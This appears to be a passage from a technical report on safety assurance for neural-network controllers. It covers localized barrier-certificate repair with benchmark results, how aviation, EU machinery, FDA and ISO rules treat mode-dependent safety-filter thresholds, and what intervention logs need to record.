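Zheng and colleagues recommend writing such conditions as assume–guarantee contracts. Each contract lists the assumptions made for a component, such as sensor quality, maximum delays and operating conditions, and the requirements its output should meet when those assumptions hold. They stress that a contract for a learned component documents these expectations but does not by itself guarantee that they will be met. They also recommend keeping contracts under version control and revising them when the model, its training data or the conditions of use change.

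Some conditions, such as the grip of the road ahead, are hard to check. If the conditions are listed, reviewers can at least see which ones depend on a forecast or an indirect measurement.

### Repairing a certificate after deployment

A permanent change in the surroundings, such as a new obstacle in a mine tunnel, can also invalidate a proof. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for restoring the proof without repeating all the work.

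The proof relies on a barrier certificate, a function that is positive in every unsafe state and zero or negative in every permitted starting state. After each control step, its value must be at most λ times the previous value, where λ is between 0 and 1. A value that starts at or below zero can then never become positive, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. (The sign is the opposite of that used for control barrier functions, which are positive inside the safe set.)

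When an obstacle appears, the software draws a box around it and keeps the old certificate and controller everywhere else. Inside the box, it tries up to three repairs, starting with the cheapest:

1. It recalculates only the last layer of the neural network that represents the certificate. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.
2. It adjusts the controller inside the box as well.
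3. It retrains both the controller and the certificate, but only for the box.

The software then checks crossings into and out of the box, because two certificates can each be valid in their own region but fail when the system moves between them. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the old certificate's values range from −0.5 to −0.2 in the states from which the system can enter the box. The new certificate must be at most 0.9 × −0.5 = −0.45 in every state where the system arrives. A similar condition applies when the system leaves the box.

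Lv and colleagues tested the method on four simulated systems, adding five obstacles to each. The table gives times for the first three obstacles.

| System | Full retraining, first obstacle | Repair, first obstacle | Repair, second obstacle | Repair, third obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s | 14 s | 14 s |
| Benchmark B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s | 54 s | 11 s |
| Car climbing out of a valley | 1,114 s | 322 s | 29 s | 29 s |
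| Pendulum | Failed | 932 s | 83 s | 86 s |

The repair succeeded for every obstacle. Full retraining, limited to two hours, failed for the pendulum and for every obstacle after the first on the other systems. In the only three cases where retraining worked, repair was about 22, 26 and 3.5 times faster, an average of 17.3. After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2% lower than with the original controller.

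The researchers also compared repair with a safety filter that intervened whenever necessary. In 200 runs of benchmark B1 with three obstacles, the filter intervened 1,354 times, used 573 seconds of computing time and succeeded in 97% of runs. The repaired system succeeded in all 200, and the repairs took 96 seconds in total. Repair has the advantage when a machine meets the same obstacle repeatedly, because the repair only has to be calculated once.

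Until a repair is complete, the machine has no valid proof for the changed surroundings. For the pendulum's first obstacle, this gap would have lasted more than 15 minutes, so a real machine would have to wait or rely on a backup. On the two slower systems, reducing the box to 60% of its normal size made the repair fail, and enlarging it by 40% required local retraining, which took about 7 and 14 minutes.

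The method handles a new unsafe area but not a change in the physics. Ice, for example, may invalidate the old certificate over a large region, leaving no small box to repair. The method also assumes that the perception software has located the obstacle correctly. Nobody reviews the new certificate before the machine uses it, so a regulator would have to approve the repair and checking software in advance.

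### What standards and regulations allow

The clearest answer on changing thresholds comes from aviation. ASTM International's standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers runtime assurance and was written mainly for unmanned aircraft. It defines the threshold at which the monitor intervenes and specifies that this threshold "may be static or dynamic and is determined during design". The definition does not mention operating modes, but a threshold that varies with the mode is dynamic, so a mapping from mode to threshold that is frozen at design time fits. A mapping learned in service does not seem to fit unless the design has already determined the limits of what it can learn.

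F3269 also restricts how an aircraft may estimate its mode. The monitor may not directly use data from a source that lacks sufficient evidence of reliability. Another component must first validate the data and check it for consistency, so the output of an unverified neural network could not set the threshold on its own. The standard allows upgrades to the unverified controller after certification, with the aim that these require only small changes to the approval. This flexibility does not extend to the threshold that limits the controller.

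#### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It covers industrial robots and many other machines, but generally not cars, aircraft, ships or trains.

The regulation directly addresses modes that a person selects. If a machine's modes need different protective measures, the machine must have a selector that can be locked in each position, with one mode per position. Manufacturers may replace the selector with another method that restricts certain functions to certain categories of operator. The regulation has no corresponding provision for modes that software infers, so those fall under the general rules for control systems.

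Under these rules, the manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during the machine's learning phase, if this could lead to a hazardous situation. A frozen mapping can probably comply, because the manufacturer assesses all its thresholds beforehand and the machine only applies them. The separation rule for industrial robots already produces limits that vary in this way. For an updatable mapping, the manufacturer would have to show that no update could create a hazard, which is difficult if updates can relax the threshold.

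Stricter rules apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which must stay within their defined task and movement space and be correctable at all times. According to the European Parliament's summary, a third party must assess safety components that have self-evolving behaviour and use machine learning to ensure safety functions. A learned controller behind a conventional safety filter may fall outside this category if the filter alone ensures safety. A learned mode estimator that sets the filter's threshold would be harder to exclude, because the safety function depends on it.

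The number of systems this affects is uncertain. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, notes that the regulation gives no technical definition of self-evolving behaviour, and interprets the term broadly enough to include neural networks that are frozen after training. The regulation's wording partly supports a narrower reading that excludes them, since it requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its life, and a frozen network does not evolve in that sense. Until authorities or courts settle the question, a manufacturer that relies on the narrower reading risks skipping a compulsory assessment.

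The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will move into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation will still start to apply in January 2027. Whether the new requirements will cover inferred modes depends on legislation that the European Commission has yet to adopt.

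#### US medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure that suits updatable mappings better. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices seek approval for future changes in advance. The plan describes the changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application. The National Law Review reports that a plan can cover both changes that software makes automatically and changes that need human action. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, add that the guidance explains when a change still requires a new application.

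The FDA's summary of the guidance does not mention thresholds that depend on the operating mode. It does imply that an insulin monitor applying an approved rule to new readings is working as designed and has not been modified, whereas refitting the monitor's threshold β from a patient's records changes the device. A plan could limit β to between 1.5 and 2.5 units of insulin on board and specify which records the software may use and which tests a new value must pass. It would also have to assess the effect of a wrong value.

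#### The international specification in preparation

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is an international technical specification on AI and functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control equipment working correctly. The comment period for the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* states that Part 2, which is guidance, covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. This scope includes the basic arrangement of a learned controller and a safety filter, but it does not mention thresholds that vary with mode.

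ISO/IEC's earlier *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers the same two arrangements. It is a technical report that describes methods and risk factors, so manufacturers can draw on it for a safety argument, but it contains no requirements to certify against.

### Records for reconstructing an intervention

After an intervention, investigators need to know which threshold applied and why. With a fixed threshold, they can look it up in the design documents. An adjustable threshold may have lasted only a fraction of a second, so the machine has to record it. This is what an entry might contain for a car that checks its gap 20 times a second:

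| Record | Example | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Time and versions | 14:02:07.35, software 8.2, threshold table 3.1 | Identifies the rules in force |
| Measured state | Speed 20 m/s, gap 52.2 m | Can reveal a faulty sensor |
| Mode and confidence | Wet 97%, dry 2.6%, ice 0.4%; modes below 1% discarded | Can reveal a misjudged mode |
| Threshold and inputs | 51.5 m, from b = 4, σ = 0.5 and k = 3 | Can reveal a wrong threshold for the mode |
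| Proposed action | Maintain speed | Shows what the learned controller would have done |
| Reason | Predicted gap of 51.2 m is below the threshold | Explains why the filter acted at that moment |
| Action taken | Full braking | Allows comparison with what the car did |

The log should record the estimator's confidence along with the operating mode, because an entry containing only "wet" would look the same whether the estimator was 97% or 51% sure. The reason logged for an intervention should be the comparison that triggered it, recorded at the time, because an explanation written afterwards may be plausible but wrong.

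The machine should record every cycle, because a log of interventions alone would miss the most dangerous failures. If the estimator mistakes ice for dry road, the filter may not intervene until it is too late, and the log would contain no earlier entries to examine. At 100 bytes per entry and 20 entries a second, recording every cycle takes 7.2 MB an hour, or about 21 GB a year for a car driven eight hours a day. Camera images need far more space, so the car could overwrite them after a few minutes unless an intervention or a collision occurs.

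The European Union's machinery rules require some of this. For control systems with self-evolving behaviour, software-based safety systems must be able to record data about their safety decisions, and manufacturers must ensure that the data are kept for one year. A separate log, kept for five years, covers "an intervention" and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale. "Intervention" here probably means someone altering the machine or its software, as it does elsewhere in the regulation, rather than a filter overriding a controller. Both records serve only to demonstrate compliance when a national authority asks, and the regulation does not explicitly require them to include the mode, confidence or threshold.

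IBF Solutions reports that industry representatives asked to postpone the five-year log requirement until December 2027. The amendments reproduced in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* contain no such delay.

Manufacturers can test whether their records are complete by feeding the logged measurements into the same software version and comparing the resulting threshold with the logged one. For an updatable mapping, they also need a copy of the mapping the machine was using at that moment, because the original software's version number no longer identifies it. If the replay gives a different threshold, either an input is missing from the log or the machine was not running the version it recorded.
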